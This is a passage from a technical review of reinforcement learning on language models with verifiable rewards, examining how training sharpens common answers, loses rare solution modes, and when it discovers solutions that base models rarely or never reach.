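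Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) that even the best answer can become extremely rare in this way. They measure coverage by the average number of samples needed to see an optimal answer. They construct a single prompt on which the base model gives an optimal answer at least one time in six, and they train with exact gradients and a separate score for each answer. The average reward rises throughout training, but before it comes within ε of its maximum, the probability of an optimal answer falls to a level exponentially small in 1/√ε. The result holds for any learning rate up to 1/5, either without a KL penalty or with one of any weight.

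The formula pᵢ(Rᵢ − J) shows how the best answer can become less likely during training. An answer that is more common and only slightly worse gets a larger update. As that answer becomes more likely, J rises, which reduces the best answer's advantage and makes its update smaller still. A strong penalty would limit this drift, but it would also keep the policy from coming within ε of the best reward. Huang, Jiang and colleagues find that a penalty weak enough to let the policy get that close counteracts the drift noticeably only after the best answer has become exponentially rare. Their example is a worst case built to show that this failure is possible, and it doesn't establish how often the failure occurs on real prompts.

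### What small groups add

Real training estimates the gradient from small groups of samples. A group of G outputs contains no example of a mode with probability w in a fraction (1 − w)^G of cases:

| Probability of the mode, w | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 43.0% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |
| 0.001 | 99.2% | 98.4% | 93.8% |
| 0.0001 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.4% |

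If the missing mode is the only correct one, every output in the group fails, and the prompt contributes no policy gradient at that step. If another correct mode is present, the group produces an update that favours that mode.

Chance can also separate modes that start out equal. Under the exact gradient, two modes with the same probability and reward stay equal, but sampling introduces small differences, and whichever mode is larger then grows faster. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, simulated a policy with 300 possible responses, 40 of them correct and divided evenly between two modes. In 50 trials at each of three group sizes (8, 16 and 32), the two modes drifted apart at every size, generally further with smaller groups. This drift probably also explains why some of GX-Chen and colleagues'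 runs, in which a model could answer either 1 or 2, settled on the answer that the base model gave less often.

In a further 900 trials, which also included modes of unequal size and a KL penalty, Li, Galhotra and Cardie counted a mode as under-sampled if a group would contain fewer than one example of it on average. In 92.4% of the trials, one mode became under-sampled within 1,000 steps. Only 2.6% of those modes recovered within the next 200 updates, though more might have recovered with a longer follow-up. In groups of eight, even a mode with a probability of 12% counts as under-sampled, so the simulation suggests that a mode can start to disappear while a user would still see it regularly.

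### How other prompts change a mode's probability

A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a prompt on which every sample fails doesn't stay as it was. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, describe the effect of one small update. If the model trains on answer y to prompt x, the log-probability of answer y′ to another prompt x′ changes by approximately

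η · A(x, y) · K

where η is the learning rate, A the advantage, and K the dot product of the gradients of the two log-probabilities. If the gradients point in similar directions, K is positive, and rewarding y also makes y′ more probable. If they point in opposing directions, rewarding y makes y′ less probable.

Nguyen and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They tracked the probability that each model assigned to correct answers its base model had written for problems outside the current batch. On average, updates lowered these probabilities by more as training went on. Between pairs of checkpoints, larger declines coincided with larger falls in pass@128. Because the measure uses the exact text of the base model's answers, it would also fall if a policy solved the same problems in different words. The link with pass@128 is therefore more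 convincing evidence than the decline alone.

In their clearest example, Qwen2.5-Math models have two recognisable modes, solving some problems by writing code and others by reasoning in ordinary language. Ordinary language was initially more accurate on the training problems, while code was more accurate on a test set called Minerva. Over training, the model gradually stopped using code on Minerva as well. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, pass@1 on Minerva rose from 16.8% to 24.0%, while pass@256 fell from 70.7% to 65.1%. The model appears to have learned a general preference for ordinary language from the training problems and applied it to problems where code worked better.

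### Zhou's account of boundary prompts

Zhou models the combined effect of missing samples and shared weights using two modes, a correct one with probability w and a wrong one. The KL-penalised objective favours the correct mode, but when groups are small, most updates on a hard prompt include no correct sample. Meanwhile, updates on easier prompts change the shared weights and make the policy less varied, and the correct mode may become so unlikely that it stops being sampled before training has reinforced it.

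Zhou assumes that by the end of training, the policy is always correct on a prompt if w started above a threshold, and always wrong if w started below it. For a prompt that started below the threshold with w = 0.01, pass@256 would fall from 92.4% to 0. The threshold is a simplification that Zhou does not derive from GRPO.

Sampling error cannot cause this loss by itself. Suppose each prompt had its own two scores, and a group of G answers contained m correct ones. The update would raise the correct mode's score in proportion to m(1 − m/G), which is never negative. A series of groups with no correct answers would leave the mode's probability unchanged. For that probability to fall, either other prompts must affect it through the shared weights, or the correct answers must divide into several competing modes.

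To test the account, Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, with three random seeds. Boundary prompts are those the base model solves less than 10% of the time but that are above Zhou's out-of-reach limit, so w is between about 0.002 and 0.10. On the whole test set, GRPO raised pass@1 from 10.2% to 25.1% and hardly changed pass@256 (69.1% to 68.3%). But on the boundary prompts in a separate set of 3,000 held-out problems, pass@256 fell by 39 percentage points.

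Base anchoring, Zhou's method for keeping modes, served as the experimental intervention. It replaced the reward update with the penalty whenever eight base-model answers to a prompt were all wrong. The rule deliberately protects prompts with small w, and with w = 0.01 it protects them 92.3% of the time. It covered about 70% of the training prompts. With anchoring, pass@1 on the test set rose further, to 29.0%, and pass@256 reached 73.0%. Zhou also compared several simpler changes in single runs:

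| Training method | Pass@1 | Change in pass@256 on boundary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25.0% | −39 points |
| Anchoring a random 70% of prompts | 22.4% | −24 points |
| KL penalty on all prompts | 23.8% | −18 points |
| Stopping after 300 of 1,000 steps | 25.0% | −16 points |
| Bonus for varied outputs | 22.9% | −13 points |
| Leaving out the prompts that anchoring would protect | 26.7% | −12 points |
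| Base anchoring | 28.8% | +2 points |

The most informative comparison leaves out the hard prompts. When the policy trained only on prompts that the base model could sometimes solve within eight attempts, it still lost 12 points on held-out boundary prompts, so training on easier prompts does some damage. With the hard prompts included, it lost 39 points, so they can't have been as inactive as the simplest version of the account implies. One possible reason is that the occasional group with a single success strongly reinforces that solution at the expense of others.

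The direction of the results is consistent across seeds, but their size is less certain. Zhou reports that GRPO lost an average of 654 boundary prompts that the base model had solved, and that anchoring reduced the number to 91. A supplementary table gives only 201 lost prompts for GRPO across all prompts, which is impossible if both counts use the same set. Zhou does not explain the difference. The main comparison covers only one model family, and each control was run only once, without tuning.

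### A lower bound on the number of samples

Theorists have tried to say how many samples it takes to find a rare answer. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, express the difficulty through the coverage coefficient

C_cov = the largest value of π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over all prompts x and answers y

where π\* is the target distribution of the KL-penalised objective. Roughly speaking, it is the number of base-model samples needed before a high reward turns up by chance.

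On the second prompt of the running example, only B works. At β = 0.05, B's target probability there is nearly 1 and its base probability is 0.001, so the coverage coefficient is about 1,000. On the first prompt the coefficient is only 9.9, because the target keeps B at about 1%. The coefficient measures how hard it is to reach the target distribution, so it doesn't reflect the rarity of a mode that the target leaves rare.

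The lower bound applies to any algorithm that learns by drawing samples and checking their rewards. Such an algorithm must either check the rewards of at least one eighth of all possible answers, which is hopeless for text, or draw a number of samples of at least the order of

min(e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C_cov)

Here d is the number of features that describe each answer, and rewards differ by at most 1. When d is at least 1/β³, the first term no longer matters. At β = 0.05, the second term is about 22,000. For a problem like the second prompt, the coverage coefficient is therefore the smallest of the three, at 1,000.

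The proof uses a problem in which only one of many answers is good. The base model rarely produces that answer, and the other answers give almost no information about which one it is. An algorithm can try parameter settings until one favours the good answer, which takes exponentially many attempts as d grows, or it can sample the base model until the answer appears.

The theorem assumes a simplified class of policies in which the reward-dependent part of each answer's score is a weighted sum of the answer's features. This resembles a language model in which only the last layer changes. The target must belong to this class, and the algorithm sees an answer's features only after sampling it. The bound holds no matter which policies in the class the algorithm samples from.

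Several things remain possible under the bound:

- It counts samples, and an algorithm may need far fewer reward checks. Foster and colleagues give a method that uses a moderate number of checks and a number of samples polynomial in the coverage coefficient, so good coverage is sufficient as well as necessary in their setting.
- It describes the hardest problems with a given coverage coefficient. On an easier problem, successes with other answers may lead towards the rare one.
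- Under further assumptions, exploring one token at a time replaces the coefficient for whole answers with one for single tokens. If the target makes each of ten tokens twice as likely as the base model does, the whole answer becomes 1,024 times as likely, but each step requires only a factor of 2.
- It covers only learners that sample from these policies, and says nothing about one that receives a worked solution from elsewhere.

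Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, analyse policy gradients themselves, for a similar model with one correct answer per prompt. If the sampling policy gives the correct answer a probability of at least α, the number of reward checks needed grows in proportion to 1/α. If the base model does no better than random guessing on a prompt, that number can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. In their simulations, prompts that started with a probability near zero stayed there when the reward scored only the finished answer, but improved when it scored every token. Because each prompt has only one correct answer, the analysis covers finding B on the second prompt but not B's competition with A on the first.

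Policy-gradient training can miss a rare mode even after sampling it. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) constructs tasks in which a wrong intermediate step sometimes leads to a correct final answer. If the base model chooses the right step often enough, training strengthens it. Otherwise, the right step may offer no clear advantage in final reward, and training can settle on the wrong one even after the policy has sampled both.

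### Counting successful groups

These bounds give orders of magnitude but not constants. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) looked for an actual threshold. They trained small language models from scratch on text puzzles so that they could control exactly how often the models had seen a useful action.

In each puzzle, an agent has to remove obstacles to leave a room. Two tools lie beside each obstacle, such as a key and a hammer beside a locked chest. The familiar tool normally works 80% of the time. In 5% of cases in the main experiments, the rule has changed without any sign, so the familiar tool never works and the other one does. The probability that the rule has changed is 21% after one failure and 57% after two, at which point switching tools becomes the better choice.

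Each base model had 10.7 million parameters and trained on 9 million games. In some games the player switched tools at sensible moments, and in the rest the player kept trying the familiar tool until it had failed four times, which was too late to help. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues changed the mixture to vary how often the player switched after two failures, from 1 in 23 decisions to 1 in 23,000. They then trained the models with GRPO, without a KL penalty and without dividing by the group's standard deviation. A standard run had 102,400 attempts, with a reward of 1 for leaving the room in time.

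Near the boundary, most runs learned to switch for either all nine tested rules or none. Of 210 runs, 138 learned it for none, 53 for all nine, and 19 for some. When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 decisions, nine of ten runs with groups of 4 or 16 learned it. When it appeared in at most 1 of 232, none of 90 runs did. Training even cut the base model's small probability of switching by a quarter to a half, because the familiar tool kept earning rewards.

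The best predictor of success was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win. If the base model does so with probability qᵢ on problem i, the group size is N, and each problem appears r times, the count is

D = Σᵢ r[1 − (1 − qᵢ)^N]

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues calculated D before training and fitted a curve to the outcomes of 400 runs. They counted a run as taking off if it learned more than half of the rules. Runs with about 10 expected successful groups had a 10% chance of taking off, those with about 35 had a 50% chance, and those with about 80 had a 90% chance.

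The count explains several results that the number of attempts alone does not:

- **Group size.** With the more common switch, 102,400 attempts make 25,600 groups of 4 but only 400 groups of 256. Nine of ten runs took off with the small groups and one of ten with the large ones. A second success in the same group adds little.
- **Repeated problems.** Showing the same 400 problems eight times instead of once raised the number of runs that took off from one to ten out of ten. Each repeat makes a new group, although it also uses more attempts.
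- **Larger budgets.** The switch that appeared in 1 of 232 decisions, which no run had learned on the standard budget, took off in 15 of 20 runs with four or eight times the budget. The curve had predicted 15.1.

Repetition helped more than the count predicts. When the researchers held the number of groups fixed and showed each problem 1, 4, 8, 32 or 64 times, 6, 6, 8, 10 and 10 out of ten runs took off, respectively. The count uses the base model's success rates, but those rates rise during training. Restarting from the base model hurt because it discarded that progress. Nine of ten runs took off when each used the whole budget, but when the budget was split into eight restarts, at least one took off in only three of ten trials.

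Suppose a prompt has only one correct mode, as rare as those in the earlier sections, with a success probability of 0.0001, and each group contains 16 samples. A group includes a success with probability 1 − 0.9999¹⁶, or about 0.0016, so getting 35 successful groups takes about 22,000 groups on average, or 350,000 samples. Groups of 4 would also take about 350,000 samples, because even a group of 16 is very unlikely to contain two successes. Group size matters mainly when a mode is common enough for groups to contain several successes.

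The 22,000 groups can be spread across many prompts. In the puzzles, successes on different problems added up because they taught the same skill. An ordinary run may sample a correct method often enough if the method is useful on thousands of prompts, but if it solves only one, the run would have to return to that prompt 22,000 times.

The threshold of 35 is specific to this puzzle world and training recipe. Across twelve changes to the recipe, the count of successful groups was always a better predictor than the number of attempts or of distinct problems, but the threshold varied. Lower learning rates or a simpler optimiser raised it two- to threefold, and a strong KL penalty or division by the standard deviation raised it by about half. Changing the model size from 1.3 million to 85 million parameters made no detectable difference, though all these models are tiny by current standards.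 The researchers also tried the puzzles on OLMo-3-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, but it made too many invalid moves for them to train it this way.

Zhou's results give another reason not to apply the number to other tasks. That training run contained 256,000 groups of eight. If a tenth of them came from prompts with w = 0.01, about 2,000 of those would have included a success. That is far more than 35, yet boundary prompts still lost coverage. Hard mathematics problems probably have less in common with each other than the puzzles do, so a success on one problem helps less with another.

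### When a skill spreads to prompts where it never succeeded

Shared weights can also help a rare mode. In one run by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, the policy never tried the alternative tool on one of the nine rules during training, yet its probability of switching to that tool on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Training had reinforced a general habit of trying the other tool after the familiar one fails, and that habit carried over to the untried rule. How often the policy had tried the switch at a particular decision barely predicted whether that decision improved.

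Such transfer is compatible with Foster and colleagues' lower bound, because the hidden answer in their proof has no useful relation to the answers the algorithm can easily find. The puzzles are close to the opposite extreme, because all nine tested rules, and thirty others in the base model's training data, have the same structure. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest that a shared mechanism inside the model explains the transfer, but they have not looked for it.

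*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives a simple calculation of how much transfer from easier problems could help with longer solutions. If a solution needs five steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.3, it completes the solution with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. If training on easier problems raises the probability for each step to 0.7, the model completes the solution with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.168. The share of 16-sample groups with at least one complete solution would rise from about 4% to 95%, without any training successes on the hard problem. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that practice on easy problems improves them equally on hard ones. The paper also warns that training for average reward can overwrite abilities that only a minority of tasks need.

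## Has reinforcement learning taught language models solutions their base models did not reach?

In at least one controlled experiment, reinforcement learning taught a model to write programs that its base model had not produced in 128 attempts per problem. In most large comparisons, however, when both models get hundreds or thousands of attempts, there are more problems that only the base model solves than problems that only the trained model solves. How much these results conflict depends on the number of attempts and on what the researchers accept as a solution.

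### The finding that opened the dispute

The dispute began in April 2025 with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, by Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. Most of the mathematics models were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, trained using GRPO with a reward for correct answers only. The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose to between 128 and 1,024. On the Minerva test set, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128.

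Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model did not, and failed to solve four that the base model did.

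The trained model's less random sampling explains only part of the gap in pass@k. Yue and colleagues raised the model's temperature, which evens out the token probabilities, until its outputs were as varied as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

The change over training is clearest in a run on Omni-MATH, where they trained Qwen2.5-7B without a KL penalty:

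| Training step | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Pass@256 fell even on the training problems, which points to the training process and not to the objective.

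The loss was small at first. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, using the step-150 results for GRPO. Models trained with three of the six had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on the Omni-MATH test problems, and all six did on MATH500, an easier set.

Their strongest claim is that the base model could already produce all the reasoning in the trained model's answers. The main evidence is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is low when a model predicts a text well. On two AIME problems, the base model gave the trained model's answers perplexities in the lower part of the range it gave its own answers.

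The perplexity test used only two problems, and averaging over tokens can hide a rare step. If one decisive token in a 1,000-token answer has a probability of one in a million, and the others are as predictable as usual, that token raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%. The test therefore shows that the trained model's answers have ordinary perplexity under the base model, but not that the base model would produce them in a realistic number of attempts.

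Distillation trains a model on answers written by a stronger one. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, distilled from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, stayed well above its base model at every k tested. This shows that a network of that size could solve more problems than its base version did, so the fall in pass@k under reinforcement learning was not caused by a limit of the model itself.

### Matching successes problem by problem

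Wu and colleagues covered a wider range of models and compared successes before and after training problem by problem, because pass@k curves do not show which problems each model solved. They counted a problem as gained if the trained model solved it at least once and the base model never did, and as lost if the reverse was true. In the main comparisons, they drew 4,096 or 8,192 samples per problem in mathematics and 1,024 or 2,048 in other subjects.

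Wu and colleagues' main test case was ProRL, NVIDIA's recipe for long reinforcement learning runs. Its developers, several of whom also co-wrote Wu and colleagues' paper, had argued that prolonged training lets a model solve problems its base model cannot. ProRL starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model already distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It uses GRPO with a KL penalty and periodically resets the reference model so that the penalty does not hold the policy near its starting point.

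| Trained model | Solved by both models | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Losses exceeded gains for every model. The two 14-billion-parameter models lost the fewest problems, but their size may not be the reason, because their comparisons used fewer samples and left out a programming benchmark. Of ProRL-1.5B-v2's 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics.

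These totals leave out Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles on which ProRL had trained and where discovery seems most likely. Wu and colleagues tested those puzzles separately, with up to 16,384 samples each, and concentrated on tasks that ProRL's developers had singled out as hard for the base model:

| Puzzle | Base model, one attempt | ProRL, one attempt | Largest k | Base model at that k | ProRL at that k |
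|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 12% | 96% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Dice probabilities | 0% | 18% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| Boxnet (planning) | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
| Leg counting | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |

Hard graph colouring is a clear case of sharpening. ProRL made a correct answer eight times as likely on the first attempt, but the base model solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. Boxnet is the best candidate for discovery, since the base model was still well behind the trained model after 16,384 attempts. On leg counting and family relationships, training made a correct first attempt more likely, but the trained model no longer solved some puzzles that the base model could.

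Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gains but have tested neither. A base model may sometimes get each step of a solution right but rarely all of them together, and training would then make the combination more reliable. Or it may reach a usable answer but write it in a form the checker rejects.

They also measured how well the models predicted solutions written by stronger models. On AIME 2024 problems that neither model solved, the perplexity of solutions by Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 8.8 under the base model to 14.9 under ProRL. On the gained problems in OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, it fell from 1.65 to 1.38. Training thus made working solutions to the unsolved problems less likely, which would make them harder to discover later.

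In another comparison, with 256 samples per problem, Wu and colleagues changed only the training method. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same set of about 103,000 mathematics problems, once by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce written solutions, and once by reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning they used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps sampling until it has groups with both right and wrong answers.

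| Test set | Base model, pass@256 | Supervised, pass@256 | Supervised, gained / lost | DAPO, pass@256 | DAPO, gained / lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva | 63.2% | 66.9% | 28 / 18 | 55.2% | 12 / 34 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.2% | 81.8% | 49 / 25 | 72.9% | 25 / 61 |
| MATH500 | 96.4% | 99.0% | 15 / 2 | 95.2% | 6 / 12 |
| AIME 2025 | 50.0% | 63.3% | 5 / 1 | 56.7% | 2 / 0 |

Supervised fine-tuning did not lower pass@256 on any of six test sets, while DAPO lowered it on four. DAPO was often better with few attempts. On Minerva, for example, it solved 40.8% of problems on the first try, compared with 36.0% for supervised fine-tuning. The two methods used different information, since supervised fine-tuning trained on complete solutions and DAPO used only whether the model's own answers were right. As in the distillation experiment, training on examples from outside the policy let the model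 solve more new problems than rewarding its own samples did.

### How a falling total can hide gains

Pass@k on a test set is an average, so it falls whenever a model loses more problems than it gains, even if the gains are real. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that this usually happens. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs (passes) through about 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight samples per prompt and no KL penalty. They then drew 256 samples for each of 976 problems from AIME 2025, Minerva and OlympiadBench that the model had not trained on.

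The base model solved 711 of these problems and missed 265. After two epochs, the trained model solved 70 of the 265. By the end of training, it solved only 38 of the 265 and no longer solved 152 of the 711. The total fell by 114, so reporting only the total would leave out the 38 newly solved problems.

Some of the 38 gained problems are probably due to luck, since a second set of 256 samples from the base model could easily solve some problems that the first set missed. Chen and colleagues calculated that chance alone would put all of a problem's successes in the second set 50% of the time if there was one success and 3% of the time if there were five. Of the 38 problems, 17 had at least two correct answers and only three had at least five.

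Chance cannot explain the imbalance, though. Sampling an unchanged model twice would produce about as many gains as losses on average, and here losses were four times as common. The gap is wider among changes backed by more correct answers. The base model answered 32 of the lost problems correctly at least five times, while the trained model did so for only three of the gained problems. Training did make some new problems solvable, but this run gives firm evidence for only a few.

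Most of the improvement in pass@1 came early in training, but much of the decline in pass@256 came later. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Meanwhile, the success rate on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%. A DAPO run by Wu and colleagues followed a similar course. On OlympiadBench, it had gained 13 problems and lost 22 by step 30, and had gained 5 and lost 61 by step 300.

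Chen and colleagues call the later updates overtraining and explain them with the slope of pass@k. If a problem's success probability p rises slightly, pass@k rises at the rate

k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

With k = 256, the rate at which pass@k rises with p is 256 at p = 0 and about 4 × 10⁻¹³ at p = 1/8. A prompt with one success in eight samples has an estimated p of 1/8, so by this estimate, improving on it further would add almost nothing to pass@256. Further updates on that prompt can still concentrate the policy on a few solutions and hurt performance on other prompts. In their run, the share of prompts with seven or eight successes rose from 16% to 64%, so the later epochs trained mostly on problems the policy already solved reliably.

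To test the explanation, they trained separate models, each updated only on prompts with a chosen number of successes in the current group of eight. With zero successes, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder test sets. Higher numbers led to progressively larger declines.

When every sampled answer to a prompt is wrong, GRPO gives each one an advantage of zero. With Chen and colleagues' update, the policy can still learn from these prompts, because each wrong answer gets a negative advantage. This lowers the probability of the sampled mistakes and leaves more probability for all other answers, including correct ones the policy has not sampled.

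A base model that fails a problem in all eight samples may still be able to solve it. If its success rate is 5%, eight samples will all fail 66% of the time, but 256 samples will almost certainly include a success. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from problems that the base model could already solve occasionally. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning need not lower pass@256, which is weaker than showing that the model learned solutions its base model could not reach.

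Chen and colleagues also take the slope argument too far when they conclude that updates on a prompt with a success cannot extend what a model can solve. A single success justifies ignoring a prompt only if the model solves that prompt regularly. On a prompt where only method B works, with p = 0.001, a group of eight occasionally contains a success, and the estimate of 1/8 is then far too high. The true rate of improvement is about 198, close to the maximum, and Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues count such groups towards learning a rare skill.

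### A controlled case of discovery

It is hard to know what a base model learned in pretraining when it is tested on ordinary mathematics problems. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) avoided much of this difficulty by inventing a programming language based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game. Players of the game build a factory that accepts or rejects robots according to the coloured tape each robot carries. A program can only remove colours from the front of the tape, add colours to the end, and send the robot to another step. The prompt explains the rules, but no model could have seen programs in the language before. The puzzles written for this language are part of DELTA, a benchmark that tests whether reinforcement learning can teach new procedures.

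The main experiment used one family of puzzles, in which the program must accept any tape that contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. It used 742 puzzles for training and 100 for testing. The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had already learned to follow instructions. It solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

Sun and colleagues tried three ways of rewarding it:

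1. **Pass or fail.** The model earned a reward only if its program passed every test case. Training made no progress, because the sampled programs all failed.
2. **Partial credit.** The reward was the fraction of test cases passed. The model improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, with almost no program passing every test.
3. **Partial credit, then pass or fail.** The model started from the checkpoint that partial credit had produced and switched to the stricter reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of its programs passed every test. The rate then rose quickly, and the final model solved nearly all the puzzles.

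Partial credit led the policy to produce occasional complete solutions, which the strict reward could then reinforce, but it did not teach the solution alone. Foster and colleagues' lower bound allows for learning in these two stages, because a program that passed more test cases gave a hint about the full solution.

Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise after a long plateau grokking. Policy-gradient training should produce a curve of this shape even without a sudden insight. When the toy model with one correct and one wrong mode is trained with the exact gradient from 0.1% to 99% correct, about 80% of the training time is spent reaching 1%. The early steps look like failure because each success produces an update but successes are rare, so a developer who judged such a run by its first few hundred steps would stop it too soon.

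The evidence for discovery is good but not complete. Zero successes in 128 attempts is a small test for a single puzzle, but the 100 test puzzles together make 12,800 attempts. If all of them failed, the average success probability was below about 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, with 95% confidence. At that upper limit, drawing 8,192 samples per puzzle, as Wu and colleagues did, could still solve as many as 85% of the puzzles. The failure of pass-or-fail training suggests that the true rate was lower. Each training step drew 768 samples, so a rate of 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ would have given the policy about 18 successes to learn from every 100 steps.

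The same training pattern appeared with a 14-billion-parameter model on these puzzles, and with the smaller model on another family. It did not appear on a harder family called Prepend, where partial credit slightly raised the share of test cases passed, but no program passed all of them. A warm-up can lead to a rare solution only if partial rewards rise as the model gets closer to it and the model can learn from them.

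Sun and colleagues tested transfer on a different task, writing a program that simulates balls bouncing inside moving polygons. The base model already solved some of the basic versions, so they used the pass-or-fail reward from the start. After training on six basic kinds of scene, the model solved 70–85% of new scenes of the same difficulty, but fewer than 10% of the hard ones. It also solved 60–70% of new scenes that combined two features from separate training scenes, such as a moving box and gravity. The base model solved almost none of these.

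Transfer failed when a scene needed a different kind of solution. The trained model solved almost none of the test scenes whose starting conditions made the ball repeat the same path forever. The gains therefore seem to come from reusing and combining procedures, with little sign that the model learned to invent new ones. The transfer tests used a task that the base model could partly solve, so they do not show how well the newly discovered Manufactoria skill would transfer.

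### What pass@k can establish

All these comparisons rest on whether at least one of k answers passes a check. If n answers in a row fail, the 95% upper limit on the success probability p satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Samples without a success | Upper limit on the success probability (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |
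| 8,192 | 0.037% |
| 16,384 | 0.018% |

Reporting how much the success probability has changed is therefore more informative than calling a problem unsolvable for the base model. If a base model fails all 8,192 attempts at a problem that the trained model then solves half the time, training has made success at least 1,300 times as likely, at the same level of confidence. An increase that large would matter to any user, even if the base model could already have reached the solution on rare occasions.

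The choice of k can also reverse the conclusion about the same two models. On the dice puzzles, the base model solved 2% within 8 attempts and ProRL solved 92%, which looks as if training produced new solutions. Within 1,024 attempts the figures were 48% and 100%, and within 8,192 both models solved every puzzle. On leg counting, ProRL was ahead up to 64 attempts, the two were equal at 128, and the base model was ahead from 256 on.

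A model can also reach a correct final answer through wrong reasoning, and this becomes more likely with more attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve a given problem at least once in 256 attempts with probability 23%, and in 8,192 attempts with probability above 99.9%. Real models do not guess evenly, but with as many attempts as Wu and colleagues allowed, a success on AIME is weak evidence that a model can solve the problem by reasoning. They warn that even rare checker errors can affect their counts.

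Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind some of these successes. They looked at problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and checked whether at least one correct answer had valid reasoning:

| Problems | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024, without easily guessed problems | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Visual mathematics | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

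The base models' rare successes on these problems were therefore mostly genuine, though the AIME sample is tiny. Programming provides stronger evidence because a program must pass a set of tests, so guessing seldom helps. Even there, ProRL-1.5B-v1 lost 21 problems and gained 10 on one version of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, so lucky guesses by the base model cannot explain the whole pattern.

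Stricter marking may nevertheless favour the trained models. Wu and colleagues cite work by Xumeng Wen and colleagues in which an attempt counts only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. By that measure, reinforcement learning more clearly encourages correct reasoning. A trained model that replaces lucky guesses with valid solutions has learned to reason better in a way that ordinary pass@k does not measure.

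Formatting can distort the comparison in the opposite direction. On Reasoning Gym, the base model often wrote its answers in a form that the checker did not accept, while ProRL had trained on the expected form. Wu and colleagues clarified the prompts and accepted more ways of writing the same answer before they compared the models. Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any box rather than in one required position, and the base model's scores rose on every benchmark. Without such changes, better formatting accounts for part of the apparent new ability.

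Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, so it does not establish a limit on what larger models can learn. Chen and colleagues leave open whether overtraining takes the same form at larger scale or with more varied training problems.

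## Can a different objective keep and strengthen rare modes once they are sampled?

Changing how training weights successful samples can prevent much of the loss described above, and some objectives raise a rare mode well above its share in the base model. On the first prompt of the running example, where A and B are both correct, this means giving B more weight than A. On the second prompt, which only B solves, giving every success more weight is enough. Many of the methods below do only one of these, so a method that raises pass@k may still lose B on prompts that A also solves.

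### Raising the rewards of good but rare outputs

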